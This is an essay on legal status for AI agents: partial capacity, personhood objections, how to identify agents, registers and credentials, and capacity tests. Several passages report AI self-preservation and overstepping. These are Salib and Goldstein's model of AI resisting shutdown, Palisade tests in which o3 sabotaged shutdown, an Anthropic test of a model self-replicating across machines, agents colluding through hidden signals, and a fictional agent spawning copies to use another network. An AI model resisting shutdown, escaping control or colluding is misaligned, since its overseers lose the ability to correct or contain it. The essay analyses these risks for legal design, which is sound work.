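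Schirmer's example is a company awaiting registration. The founders of a German limited company sign its articles before a notary and then wait for the entry in the commercial register. The company may need premises and staff before then, and German law lets it buy and hire in its own name as far as its formation requires. Whatever depends on registration has to wait, including limited liability. Under section 11 of the Limited Liability Companies Act, anyone who acts in the company's name before registration is personally liable. So an entity can have legal capacity without shielding anyone from its debts. A statute could likewise let the AI agent hold its $10,000 fund and pay sellers from it while the firm stays liable for the other $30,000.

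Lawmakers who give AI systems full legal personhood must justify each right or duty they leave out, whereas lawmakers who give them a partial status must justify each one they add. Schirmer's main argument for this difference is that personhood in Western legal systems is above all a moral matter, because morality demands that the law treat human beings as persons. Full personhood would put an AI system on the same legal level as human beings, so legislators would have to explain why it has no worker protection or constitutional rights. He calls this the "humanization trap".

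The difference between full legal personhood and partial capacity matters most for acts the statute doesn't cover. Suppose the statute covers only orders, and the seller asks the office-supplies agent to guarantee another customer's debt. The agent can give the guarantee if it is a full legal person, since persons generally can, but not if it has partial capacity, because buying office supplies doesn't require guaranteeing debts.

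I think Schirmer overstates the trap a little. Companies are full legal persons, and it is easy to explain why they cannot marry. The German constitution extends basic rights to domestic companies only where the nature of the right allows it. Still, subtracting rights from a company is easy partly because nobody mistakes it for a human being, and some people will mistake software that converses fluently for one.

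His method also leaves counterparties unsure what the AI agent may do. A seller would have to guess whether a judge would think the agent's function requires the power to return a faulty printer, accept a voucher instead of a refund, or agree to arbitration. A drafter can reduce the guesswork with a general clause ("whatever is needed to buy office supplies, including returns and complaints") and a short list of exclusions, such as loans and guarantees.

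Schirmer describes today's AI systems as "sophisticated servants". A trading algorithm trades for whoever deploys it, and a self-driving car drives for its passenger. Almost none of these systems purposefully pursue interests of their own. He would therefore treat them as legal subjects only so far as their function as servants requires, which he thinks could help with contract formation and even criminal law. He can imagine AI systems that need protection from their masters but does not consider this urgent. He intends the status to gain time, and compares it to driving only as fast as one can see.

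The power to order supplies passes this test easily. Granting it would also let a German court apply the rules on representatives directly, including section 166 of the Civil Code, under which a representative's knowledge counts as the principal's. The fund is harder to justify, because a servant who spends the firm's money doesn't need its own, and the fund exists for the seller's benefit. A drafter who wants a fund has to accept the protection of counterparties as a reason alongside the AI agent's function.

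### Legal actors, trading partners and chartered entities

Kurki starts from the purpose of the status and distinguishes three contexts in which people argue about AI personhood. If an AI system matters for its own sake, the discussion is about protections like an infant's. For liability, the system needs duties, and property if it is to pay compensation. For commerce, it needs ownership, the rights that arise from its own deals, and the power to change legal positions. An AI system that doesn't matter for its own sake can be a legal person only by bearing duties or exercising powers. Including a right against deletion in a commercial statute would therefore require an argument from outside commerce.

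O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, would give AI agents duties without rights. This would make them "legal actors", entities that have legal duties and whose acts the law attributes to them, whether or not they have rights. They depart from the view of software as a tool because an AI agent can reason about the law and adjust what it does. We don't blame a knife for a stabbing, they write, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. They worry most about governments' use of AI agents, because an official may refuse an illegal order that an AI agent without duties might carry out.

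The law would also require developers to build AI agents that refuse illegal instructions. O'Keefe and colleagues answer the objection that software has no intentions by arguing that an intention is largely a disposition to pursue a goal and avoid what frustrates it, which software can have. The duty to refuse wouldn't change who pays for the laptops, but the AI agent would have to refuse if the firm told it to lie to the seller about the firm's solvency.

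Kurki raises difficulties for any plan that relies on built-in obedience to the law. Developers can decline to build it in, AI agents can be wrong about the law, and some breaches of contract benefit everyone. His example of such a breach is a hotel that moves a family of four across the road at a 30% discount so that a family of twelve can have the whole building. Beneficial breaches are a minor problem for O'Keefe and colleagues, whose central examples come from criminal and constitutional law. Uncooperative developers are a bigger problem, because the plan protects nobody from software built to ignore the law.

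Salib and Goldstein expect that future AI systems as capable as people will often not share their developers' goals. Under present law, such a system would be its developer's property. If its goals overlap 40% with the developer's, it is worth much less to the developer than a replacement with 80% overlap, so the developer will want to switch it off or reprogram it. The system has reason to resist, because either step would defeat its goals.

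They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. In an example with invented numbers, each side gets 3 if humans and the AI system leave each other alone. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5 and leaves it with 0. If both attack, each gets 1. An attacker therefore gets 5 instead of 3 against a peaceful opponent and 1 instead of 0 against another attacker, so both attack.

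If the two sides can also trade, and years of trade are worth another 4 to each as long as neither destroys the other, then peace is worth 7 to each, while attacking a peaceful opponent still yields only 5. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AI systems the right to make and enforce contracts, hold property and bring tort claims. No court could enforce a promise not to destroy the other side, since nobody would be left to sue. But a court can enforce a sale of computing time in exchange for a cancer drug, and a long series of such sales gives both sides a reason not to attack.

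With these numbers, an attack is still the best response to an attack, so trade makes peace stable only if each side expects the other to keep it. If the winner could seize resources worth 10 instead of 5, the dilemma would return. Trade also requires that people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that even an AI system that is better at everything gains by hiring people for its less valuable tasks. If an hour of its time is worth $1,000 in research, it should pay a person $200 to inspect a building, even if it could do the inspection faster. That holds only while computing power is scarce enough that doing the inspection itself would take time away from research.

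Salib and Goldstein's model also leads them to reject two simpler bundles of rights and duties. They argue that duties backed by punishment deter little, because a system that already expects its owner to shut it down has nothing more to lose. Kurki thinks the threat of shutdown can work, since a system would avoid conduct that stops it from reaching its goals. These positions are compatible if shutdown follows only from misconduct, but that is rarely the case for commercial software, which companies replace whenever a better version appears. Salib and Goldstein reject a bare right not to be switched off because humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems grew more capable, and because it benefits one side only at the other's expense.

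The office-supplies agent doesn't need any of this, because it buys for the firm and keeps nothing. The proposal by Leibo and colleagues is closer to commercial practice, though they designed it for AI agents without a traceable owner. Their "Chartered Autonomous Entity" has rights to perpetuity, property and contract, and duties to keep to its mandate, be transparent, avoid harm to the wider system and maintain itself. A "flexible" version drops the duty to keep to a mandate. A temporary version drops perpetuity and adds a duty to delete itself under specified conditions. They suggest that the chartered entity resembles a for-profit company and the flexible one a non-profit. That seems backwards, since charity law usually ties a charity to its purposes more tightly than company law ties a business.

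The table compares the bundles. Its second column lists the context in which Kurki's scheme makes each item relevant.

| Item | Context | Sophisticated servant | Legal actor | Private-law rights | Chartered entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owning property | Commerce, liability | No | Not needed | Yes | Yes |
| Contracting | Commerce | For the deployer | Not needed | Yes | Yes |
| Suing | Commerce | No | Not needed | Yes | Not listed |
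| Being sued | Liability | No | Not needed | Yes, on its contracts | Yes |
| Owing duties | Liability | Only what the role requires | Yes, broadly | Later, once it has rights | Four listed duties |
| Being protected | Ultimate value | Not urgent | Left open | Through tort claims | Right to perpetuity |

I would give the office-supplies agent the rights and duties in the servant's column, plus ownership of a fund if sellers need one. I find the chartered entity's right to perpetuity the hardest item to justify for any commercial AI agent. Creditors need the agent to survive until they are paid, but a duty on the deployer or a registrar can ensure that.

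### Owners who hide behind their AI agents

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017), in *Of, for, and by the People*, accept that legislators could make AI systems legal persons but argue that they shouldn't. They mainly fear that people would use artificial persons to escape liability, and that no one could hold artificial persons to account for harming others.

Something similar happened with the International Tin Council, an organisation that states created and used to prop up the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. In 1989 the House of Lords held that its creditors could not recover the debts from the member states, because the council was a separate legal person.

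In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, Pasquale, Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk (2024) add a political version of the objection. They argue that the best analogy for robot rights is corporate rights, and that corporate rights have mainly helped capital at the expense of workers, consumers and voters. AI companies already try to use rights in this way. Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, describes a lawsuit against Character.AI over the death of a fourteen-year-old who had talked with its chatbot for months. The company argued that the chatbot's words were speech that its users had a constitutional right to receive. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept that argument at that stage of the case. OpenAI has also pleaded the First Amendment in a lawsuit over a sixteen-year-old's suicide.

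Mocanu reports the opposite view, that personality for AI systems enhances liability because it gives the victim someone to sue directly. Whether it does depends on whether the AI agent is liable in addition to the firm or instead of it. If it is liable in addition, the seller collects $10,000 from the fund and $30,000 from the firm. If it is liable instead, the seller loses the $30,000. O'Keefe and colleagues choose additional liability, and their duties for AI agents leave developers and users accountable. *Can AI Agents have Rights?* (Su and Teo, 2026) goes further and discusses rights for AI agents as a counterweight to corporate power over them. That could work only if someone other than the company exercised the rights. A drafter can deal with the Character.AI tactic in one sentence providing that no developer or deployer may rely on the AI agent's rights in its own defence.

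### Slippery slopes and off-switches

The newest objection to granting AI systems rights comes from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that almost any such right would lead step by step to human disempowerment. *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (Hoel, 2026) summarises the reasons. Rights exist to give "freedom from control". AI systems can be copied, so if they could vote, they would soon outvote everyone. People anthropomorphise AI systems more readily than companies, and AI systems can argue for their own rights, which companies can't. An AI system in charge of a company would also inherit every right that companies have won over several centuries, including the right to spend money on elections.

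Leibo and colleagues reply that the fear of opening Pandora's box rests on the assumption that there is a single authority and that any recognition it grants must lead to full equality. A bundle of rights and duties can be partial, and different authorities can grant different bundles. This shows that legislators can stop short of full equality, but Hoel and Aguirre doubt that they will. Their opponents provide some evidence for that doubt. Leibo and colleagues describe an online community of people with AI companions who have strong reasons to demand that companies keep old models running, and who could easily frame that demand as a welfare right. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that once AI agents with duties become important, people may be strongly tempted to grant them rights too.

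The risk of a slippery slope is real, but it is much greater for some rights and powers than for others. A power to order toner that the firm can withdraw at any time does not free the AI agent from anyone's control. A fund that the firm can never touch frees it to some extent, and a right against deletion does so directly. Any benefit granted to each agent, such as a vote or a tax allowance, is dangerous because agents can be copied, and whoever makes the most copies gets the most of it. The wording of the law also matters. American courts gave companies constitutional rights partly by reading the word "person" in the Fourteenth Amendment to include them. A statute that avoids that word and grants only a closed list of powers gives judges less basis for adding rights.

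Alexander and Simon (2026) address the fear of losing control more directly in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*. They ask how American courts would treat a mandatory off-switch if some future AI systems were natural persons with a fundamental right to continued existence. Weighing that right against the human right to protection from catastrophe, they conclude that the law would permit a reversible suspension that stores the system's weights and state, subject to regular safety reviews. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. If the law would permit an off-switch even for full persons, then in principle a revocable commercial status is no obstacle to one. In practice, an AI agent with money and the power to sue could delay every suspension by paying lawyers to contest it. I would therefore let the deployer, the supervisor and the courts suspend the agent first and hear objections afterwards.

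### The doctrine under the Nazis

Any drafter who borrows partial legal capacity has to consider its use against Jews in the 1930s. In 1935 the legal philosopher Karl Larenz proposed that only people "of German blood" should belong to the legal community, in place of the Civil Code's rule that every human being has legal capacity from birth. Partial capacity suited that programme because it could be used to restrict Jews' rights while the legal system kept working for everyone else.

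The doctrine wronged people by taking away rights they already had and were entitled to as human beings. A statute that gives software three powers takes nothing from anybody. This answers the objection for the office-supplies agent, but less well if AI systems come to have interests of their own. Schirmer's test would then base the status of a being with interests on its usefulness to its master, which is uncomfortably close to what the doctrine once did to people. A drafter can limit the danger by confining the statute to software and requiring the legislature to review it after a fixed period. Nothing in the statute should suggest that a human being's legal capacity depends on function.

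### What legislators have decided

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, "in the long run", a status of electronic persons for the most sophisticated robots, making them responsible for the damage they caused. More than 150 experts wrote to the Commission in 2018 to oppose the idea. In 2020 the Parliament declared that there was "no need" for legal personality. According to Mocanu, the main reason for the change was that a liable entity must have assets, and giving AI systems assets would require new rules on their capacity and transactions. The lawmakers acknowledged that a personality could consist only of obligations but still thought it too great a leap. Mocanu objects that victims may be left without redress when the chain of producers is too complex to untangle. Neither of the Parliament's resolutions is binding, and neither prevents a member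 state from creating a partial status.

In 2017 Estonian officials discussed giving AI systems a status between a legal person and a piece of property. The public knew the project as the "kratt law", after a creature in Estonian folklore that its master builds out of household junk and puts to work. In 2019 the government's expert group advised against fundamental changes, reasoning that such systems carry out the will of whoever uses them.

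Several American states have instead legislated against AI personhood. Idaho enacted the first such law in 2022, and Utah followed in 2024. According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the *California Law Review*, the legislative history of both laws suggests a belief that only *Homo sapiens* should be persons and that extending personhood any further dilutes human rights. That belief seems inconsistent with both states' continued recognition of companies as persons. North Dakota amended its general definition of "person" in 2023 to exclude AI. Hoel and Aguirre count at least four states that had prohibited AI personhood by 2026.

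In September 2026, Kentucky state representative Adrielle Camuel announced a bill that would prevent AI from being considered a person or used as a shield from criminal liability (James 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). The bill aims to ensure that people who commit crimes with AI cannot avoid responsibility (Buczek 2026, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*). A law granting AI partial status could include the same rule on criminal responsibility.

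Whether the enacted laws also bar a partial status depends on their wording:

- North Dakota's law only fixes what "person" means where the state's code uses the word. A separate statute could still give AI agents a list of powers.
- Idaho's law forbids granting "personhood" to AI and does not say how many rights amount to it. On the traditional view, an AI agent with a fund and debts of its own would already be a person, and the law would bar it. On the bundle theory, a judge could find that a few commercial powers fall short.
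- Utah's law forbids government bodies to recognise AI personhood as well as to grant it. If another state let AI agents own funds and be sued, a Utah seller might be unable to sue one at home, and the law would have cost the seller a defendant.

A later legislature could repeal or amend any of these laws. The laws don't affect the rule that an AI agent binds its deployer as a legal agent would, since that rule gives the AI agent nothing. They would probably also allow duties to be imposed on AI agents without granting them rights.

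A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 was more precise. It would have denied AI systems personhood and also barred them from owning property or serving as company directors or managers. Opponents of a partial status would do better to copy that approach than Idaho's. A supporter drafting a statute for Idaho should state in it that the listed powers do not amount to personhood.

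## Defining which AI agent holds the status

A statute that lists an AI agent's powers must also define what holds them. Older doctrines seldom raised this problem. A child has one body and a birth certificate, a Roman slave with a peculium was one man, and a company is listed in a register with its name, date of formation and address for lawsuits. Courts rarely face confusion about a human being's identity, and they handle it badly. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites a paternity case in Brazil in which a DNA test could not tell which of two identical twins was the father. Neither man admitted it, so the court ordered both to pay child support.

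Such confusion is normal for AI agents. A model is a trained system, and its weights are the billions of numbers that training produces. The same weights can run thousands of times at once, and each running copy, called an instance, has its own task and memory. The office-supplies agent might use one instance to search for laptops, another to compare prices and another to place the order. All of them might be gone ten minutes later. The firm can pause an instance, copy it in the middle of its task, merge the work of several copies or delete them. The developer can also replace the model overnight, and the AI agent may then interpret "office supplies" more broadly than it did the day before.

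Arbel and colleagues describe a fictional householder in 2030 who lets an AI agent speed up a slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model and send small open-source models to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The logs contain the name of an AI agent that nobody claims, and the small models no longer exist. The story contains one AI agent, eighteen or several dozen, depending on what one counts as an agent, and the answer to which of them used the contractor's connection depends on the same choice.

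### Four candidates for the holder

Suppose the seller wants to sue the AI agent itself over the $40,000 order. What the seller can sue depends on whether the law gives the status to the model's weights, an instance of the model, an account or credential, or an entity in a register.

| Holder | Whom the seller sues | If the firm copies the AI agent | If the developer updates the model |
|---|---|---|---|
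| The model's weights | One defendant shared by every firm that uses the model | All copies share the same debts | A new holder appears, and the debts stay with the old one |
| An instance | A running copy that may already have ended | There are two holders, and it is unclear which one owes the money | It is unclear whether the holder survives |
| An account or credential | Whoever opened the account | Every copy that uses the credential acts for the same holder | Nothing changes |
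| A registered entity | The entity, whose entry leads to an owner | The entity answers for every copy it authorised | The entity keeps its debts but may behave differently |

The weights are a poor choice because they belong to no particular firm. A $10,000 fund attached to them would have to pay for other customers' orders as well. The weights also don't determine what an AI agent will do, since its instructions and memory matter too. In an example from Arbel and colleagues, two instances of one model are told to book the same user a flight, one to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. The instances may cooperate or compete, although their weights are identical.

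An instance is closer to what most people would mean by "the agent that did it". But it will probably end before the seller's invoice is due, and the firm could escape the debt by deleting it. If the firm copies the instance after the order, the original and the copy will have the same memory of placing it.

Credentials avoid these puzzles. A credential is a secret key or token that software presents to prove what it may do. Banks and office software already use them. Arbel and colleagues point out that when an employee logs in to the messaging service Slack, the system checks her token and doesn't need to establish that she is the same person as yesterday. But a thief with the token also passes the check, and a credential cannot own a fund, so it needs a person or entity behind it. Most proposals for AI agents therefore combine a registered person or entity, which owes the money, with credentials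 that show which acts count as that person's or entity's own.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues divide the problem into thin and thick identity. Thin identity ties each act of an AI agent to a human principal, much as "know your customer" rules tie bank transfers to people. Thick identity tells AI agents apart by sorting models, instances and copies into lasting units that each pursue a coherent set of goals.

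Thin identity is enough to decide who pays for the laptops. Thick identity matters if the law is to put pressure on the AI agent as well as on the firm. Arbel and colleagues think it must, because owners often cannot foresee what an AI agent will do and, as Kolt also argues, cannot watch every step. They compare the AI agent to a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. A court may hold Walmart liable if it ordered the killings or hired carelessly, but any legal system would also hold the employee responsible, because the employee knew the plan and could have chosen not to carry it out.

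A sanction works only if it reaches the right target. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins, Anna and Betty, and a legal system that blames Anna for everything either of them does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter her. If the twins care only that one of them prospers, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and transfer her savings to Betty before a court can seize them. The law should treat the indifferent twins as two agents and the devoted twins as one, although there are two bodies in both cases. By the same reasoning, the law should count AI instances by their goals, so that a thousand instances with one shared goal are a single target and two instances with opposed goals are two.

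Nobody can yet identify an AI agent's goals reliably enough to sort instances by them. Two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals, or behave differently while pursuing the same one.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose a legal form that would make the AI agents do the sorting. An algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Humans own it and must disclose their ownership, but AI agents run it. The owner gives an AI manager a master key, and the manager issues tokens with narrower powers to other AI agents. One token might let its holder inspect network settings without changing them, and another might allow purchases up to $100.

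A public register would list the corporation's keys and could list the limits on each. The seller's software would check each order against the register in a fraction of a second and reject any that exceeded its key's limit. An order that passes the check is the corporation's, whichever instance sent it. The corporation cannot plead that an AI agent inside it acted *ultra vires*, because the law does not recognise the agents inside it as persons.

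These corporations would acquire coherent goals, the argument goes, because their managers would have reason to share control only with AI agents that have the same goals. Whatever an AI agent's goal is, it needs resources to pursue it, above all computing power, and the corporation owns them. Anyone with the master key can spend them. If the manager shares the key with an AI agent that has other goals, that agent can spend everything on those goals, and the manager has no legal remedy. So the manager should give wide powers only to AI agents that it is confident share its goals, and give the rest small tasks, tight limits and tokens that expire. For example, the Istanbul instance might let the Copenhagen instance look up taxi prices and extend its powers only as trust grows.

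Some managers will misjudge and give full powers to rival AI agents. Those agents will race to spend the corporation's money, and it will run out of computing power and cease to operate. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving corporations to be those whose managers share the same goals. Paying damages would set back those goals, so the managers would take care to avoid it. Courts would not need to know how many AI agents a corporation contained.

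### Whether AI agents would sort themselves

This argument resembles the standard economic account of why firms survive, but Arbel and colleagues report no experiment that tests it on AI agents. They built an online simulation in which readers can watch language models change their behaviour as legal penalties change. The simulation provides some evidence that AI agents respond to incentives, but no evidence about whom they would trust with a key. *Law at the Speed of AI* treats even the response to sanctions as an open empirical question.

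Arbel and colleagues conclude from tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, that some models extend their self-interest to their copies. In the tests, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when told to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself", though other models didn't show this difference. Models that already resisted did so more often when told that theirs was the only copy and would never run again. This evidence is thin, since changing a few words in a prompt can affect a model in many ways, and o3 is a 2025 model that may not represent newer ones.

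The argument also depends on managers having a stake in the corporation's future. An instance that ends ten minutes after placing one order loses nothing if the corporation goes bankrupt next month, unless it has goals beyond its own task. A manager that runs a warehouse for years fits the theory much better.

Recognising shared goals may be harder still. Arbel and colleagues concede that AI agents might not know their own goals any better than people know theirs, and that even perfect self-knowledge would tell an instance only about exact copies of itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites research in which language models recognised their own outputs and scored them above those of other models. A manager with that bias might give keys to AI agents that resemble it, whether or not they share its goals. The same paper cites work showing that AI agents can collude through hidden signals, so a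 coherent group might form and still work against the corporation's owner.

The theory predicts that selection will eliminate corporations that order more than they can pay for, but the sellers bear the loss. Selection also favours whatever keeps a corporation solvent, so one that misleads its customers without getting caught will outlast an honest competitor with higher costs. The human owner can interrupt selection. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an owner who dislikes how the AI agents spend the money can pay it all out as dividends and wind the corporation up. An AI manager that expects this has less reason to save.

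Sorting therefore seems plausible for long-lived corporations with substantial funds and doubtful for a purchasing tool. Thin identity does not depend on sorting, because the keys, the register and the disclosed owner would still give the seller a defendant if the AI agents inside the corporation never sorted themselves. A drafter can adopt those parts without the sorting theory.

### Registers and credentials

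*Law at the Speed of AI* describes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which relies on registration and credentials alone, without creating a new legal person. The register entry contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the AI system and its current state. Before each significant act, separate software checks that the running system still matches the fingerprint and that the act is within the system's written mandate, and an act outside the mandate doesn't go through.

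A copy must also have its own entry, under that of the AI agent that created it, before it first acts. Its credential can never permit more than its creator's. If the office-supplies agent may spend $5,000 an order, no helper it starts can spend more than that on an order. Revoking the creator's credential cancels all those below it. The public record shows that someone answers for the AI agent but not who. The registrar knows the name and discloses it as the law provides.

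Revoking a credential does not always end apparent authority. If the firm revokes a credential at noon and a seller whose software has not yet received the revocation accepts an order at three, the firm may still owe the price. The architecture reduces this risk by sending revocations to counterparties and giving credentials expiry dates. If a credential expires every midnight, the risk lasts at most a day. Legislation would determine whether an entry in the register counts as notice to people who have no contract with the firm.

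Existing registers do less than the new architecture. The European Union's database of high-risk AI systems records that a system exists and who provides it, but does not control what the system does. Singapore is exploring whether to adapt the internet's domain name system to track AI agents. The new architecture is unproven, and its designers are still running simulations to measure how much harm it prevents.

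Any register depends on people checking it, and Arbel and colleagues explain why many won't. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car has no chance to check the register. AI agents may present false credentials. A money launderer prefers an anonymous partner, and a busy platform may prefer not to know. Arbel and colleagues would therefore eventually require AI agents to present credentials and businesses to verify them. They would leave the rules for human customers unchanged. But an assistant that shops in its user's own account, as Perplexity's did, looks like a human customer, so nobody would ask for its credential.

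### Escaped and orphaned agents

Some AI agents may have no one controlling them. According to Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Leibo and colleagues distinguish an "escaped" AI, which acts beyond its owner's control, from an "orphan" AI, whose principal has disappeared. The office-supplies agent becomes an orphan if the firm dissolves and the agent keeps running on a prepaid server. It escapes if it copies itself to a machine the firm doesn't control.

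AI models have already carried out parts of an escape in the laboratory. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites an October 2026 test by Anthropic in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines in a network in four of five trials. The testers had made it trivially easy to break in, so the result shows what a model can do once it is inside. Each generation left notes for the next, and the share of later generations that got themselves running on new hardware rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%.

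Under the registration approach, an orphaned agent loses its authority. Its credential expires, or it fails to contact its principal within the time allowed, and every business that checks then refuses it. An AI agent that never had an owner cannot register. This stops new orders but doesn't pay for old ones. A seller who shipped the laptops a day before the firm dissolved has excellent records of the sale, but its claim is against a company that no longer exists. An escaped copy has no valid credential either, but it can still run on stolen hardware and deal with people who don't check.

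The orphan's creditors are better off if it runs an algorithmic corporation, because the corporation and its money outlast the firm that owned it. Under ordinary company law, the shares would pass to someone else, such as the dissolved firm's creditors or a dead owner's heirs. Until then, the AI manager still has the master key and can go on trading unsupervised. A drafter who uses this form should therefore have the key suspended whenever no owner on the register still exists. A copy that escapes without the key has no money, and Arbel and colleagues expect sellers of computing power to prefer customers they can sue. If a copy escapes with the key, the corporation must pay for whatever the copy does until someone cancels the key.

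Brensing would put a human-controlled holding company above the operating companies in which AI systems work, so that a responsible body remains if an AI agent escapes. He argues that requiring an identifiable principal cannot help where no human was ever meaningfully in control. But his own structure relies on people to run the holding company, which can dissolve like any other firm.

Leibo and colleagues suggest treating an ownerless AI agent like an arrested ship. A ship is in one harbour, but an AI agent may be running in three countries, so a court can seize only what the agent depends on, such as a bank balance, a rented server or a domain name. That could work well for an ownerless agent with $10,000 in an ordinary bank. It would do little about an escaped copy on stolen hardware, which is mainly a problem for network security and the police.

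### Degrees without a continuous life

Graded capacity assumes that the one who earns trust is the same one who later receives more freedom. In Germany, a child gains limited capacity to contract at seven and full capacity at eighteen. The law can set those ages because the seven-year-old and the eighteen-year-old are the same person, who keeps what she learned in between.

Suppose a statute raised the office-supplies agent's limit from $5,000 to $20,000 after a thousand orders without a serious mistake. The firm could then make a hundred copies of the AI agent the same afternoon, each with the higher limit, whereas a teenager given more legal capacity remains one person. The record is fair evidence about an exact copy doing the same job, though not about one with new instructions, and the copies would share any flaw that the thousand orders had not revealed. A sensible limit would therefore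 apply to all the copies together.

An update causes the opposite difficulty. If the developer replaces the model the day after the AI agent qualifies, the register still shows two years of faultless orders, all of them placed by the old model. Arbel and colleagues count it as a strength that an algorithmic corporation, like an ordinary company, continues when all its parts change. That is right for debts, since an update should not cancel the seller's $40,000 claim. It is less convincing for trust, since a bank would probably review the overdraft of a company that replaced its entire staff overnight, even though the company would still owe the money.

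The fingerprint in *Law at the Speed of AI* would at least reveal the change. The credential also states whether the model is fixed, versioned or vouched for by its provider, so a seller could insist on a fixed model for large orders. A statute could go further and reset the limit to $5,000 with every new version. But an AI agent whose developer updates it every two months might then never complete its thousand orders, and a firm that wanted the higher limit would have a reason to keep running an old version with known security flaws.

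## Testing whether an AI agent has the capacity

A spending limit that rises after a thousand good orders is a crude test of ability. Courts and legislators have far more experience of testing people. In *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), the UK Supreme Court distinguished three approaches. Under the status approach, capacity depends on a category the person belongs to, such as her age or diagnosis. Under the outcome approach, it depends on what she decided, and a foolish enough decision counts as proof that she could not decide. Under the functional approach, it depends on how she decided, and in particular on whether she understood what she was doing and what would probably follow.

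Each approach could supply a rule for the office-supplies agent. Under a status rule, no AI agent could spend more than $5,000 per order. Under an outcome rule, a court would cancel the $40,000 purchase if a firm of ten people had no use for that many laptops. Under a functional rule, the court would ask whether the AI agent could follow its instructions and work out what the order would cost.

Status rules are unfair to individuals, since even a shrewd seventeen-year-old has to wait until her birthday for full capacity. That objection doesn't apply to software without interests, and a seller can check an agent's category in a fraction of a second. Outcome rules leave the seller guessing whether a judge will later think the purchase foolish. A functional test is the most accurate, but no seller can carry it out at the checkout, so somebody has to test the agent beforehand.

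### The four abilities

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets out the functional test used in England and Wales. Under section 3, a person is unable to make a decision if she cannot do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in deciding, or communicate her decision.

A woman with early dementia who wants to sell her house understands the sale if she can follow an explanation in simple language. She needs to remember the price, and that she will have to move, only for as long as it takes to decide. If she knows she will have nowhere to live, but her illness keeps her from taking this into account, she cannot use or weigh it. She can communicate her decision by any means, including blinking.

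Section 1 of the Mental Capacity Act requires everyone to assume that a person has capacity until someone proves otherwise. Before treating her as unable to decide, they must take all practicable steps to help her, and they may not call her incapable merely because her choice is unwise. Courts judge capacity for a particular decision at a particular time, so she may be able to buy groceries but not to sell her house, or to sell it in the morning but not late at night.

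*JB* concerned an autistic man who wanted sexual relations but did not understand that a partner must consent throughout. The judges held that he had to be able to understand this, because the relevant information includes foreseeable consequences for other people. They also held that nobody may demand a more refined analysis than people of full capacity usually make. Few office managers read a seller's arbitration clause, so on this principle an AI agent should not fail for ignoring one. But reading the clause takes software almost no time or compute, which is a fair argument for expecting more of it.

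Parts of the Mental Capacity Act do not suit software. The presumption of capacity protects a person's freedom, and the right to make unwise decisions lets people learn from mistakes whose consequences they bear. The office-supplies agent has no freedom to lose, and the firm or the seller pays for its mistakes. A drafter can therefore reverse the presumption and require whoever wants a higher limit to prove that the agent has the ability. Section 2 also requires the inability to result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. An AI agent that misreads contracts may be working exactly as its developer built it, so a drafter would have to drop this condition. Ireland's legislators left it out even for people, as Ruck Keene, Kane and colleagues (2023) mention in *Mental capacity*.

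### Understanding a deal and acting on it

American courts have a test specifically for contracts, in section 15 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981). A mentally ill person can cancel a contract if she could not understand its nature and consequences in a reasonable manner (the cognitive test). She can also cancel if she understood the contract but could not act reasonably in relation to it, and the other side had reason to know of her condition (the volitional test).

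Both tests came up in *Sparrow v. Demonico & another* (2012), a Massachusetts case about two sisters who disagreed over their mother's house. They settled for $100,000 at a mediation. One sister, who had cried for much of that day and slurred her words, later tried to escape the settlement, claiming she had suffered a breakdown. The state's highest court enforced the settlement because she had no medical evidence of how her condition affected her understanding or conduct, and nothing showed that the terms were unreasonable.

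Reasonable terms matter because American judges still partly apply the outcome approach. The Massachusetts Appeals Court (1989) explained that a will may be capricious but a contract creates obligations on both sides, so a court may require "a baseline of reasonableness" when a person's incapacity is evident. In that case, a ninety-year-old woman had sold a house worth $115,000 for $64,900.

The volitional test describes the laptop order better than the cognitive test does, because an AI agent that can recite its $5,000 cap and then spends $40,000 has not misunderstood the cap. The requirement that the other side had reason to know of the problem is also useful, because it gives sellers a standard they can meet, as the rules on apparent authority do. Logs and test results could replace the medical evidence.

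### Judging the inside of a mind

The United Nations committee that monitors the disability convention rejects all three approaches. Article 12 of the convention guarantees disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. In its *General comment No. 1 (2014)*, the committee objects that assessors apply functional tests to disabled people in a discriminatory way. It also objects that the tests depend on assessors being able to judge "the inner-workings of the human mind" accurately, and that anyone who fails is denied a basic right. The committee wants states to support people in making their own decisions instead.

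Sándor Gurbai defends this position in *Legal capacity, mental capacity and supported decision-making*, the report of a panel discussion. He accepts that states may limit an adult's legal capacity, for example after bankruptcy or imprisonment, but not because of mental incapacity. *Reversing hard won victories in the name of human rights* (2015) argues instead that the committee's reading threatens disabled people's rights to health, justice, liberty and life.

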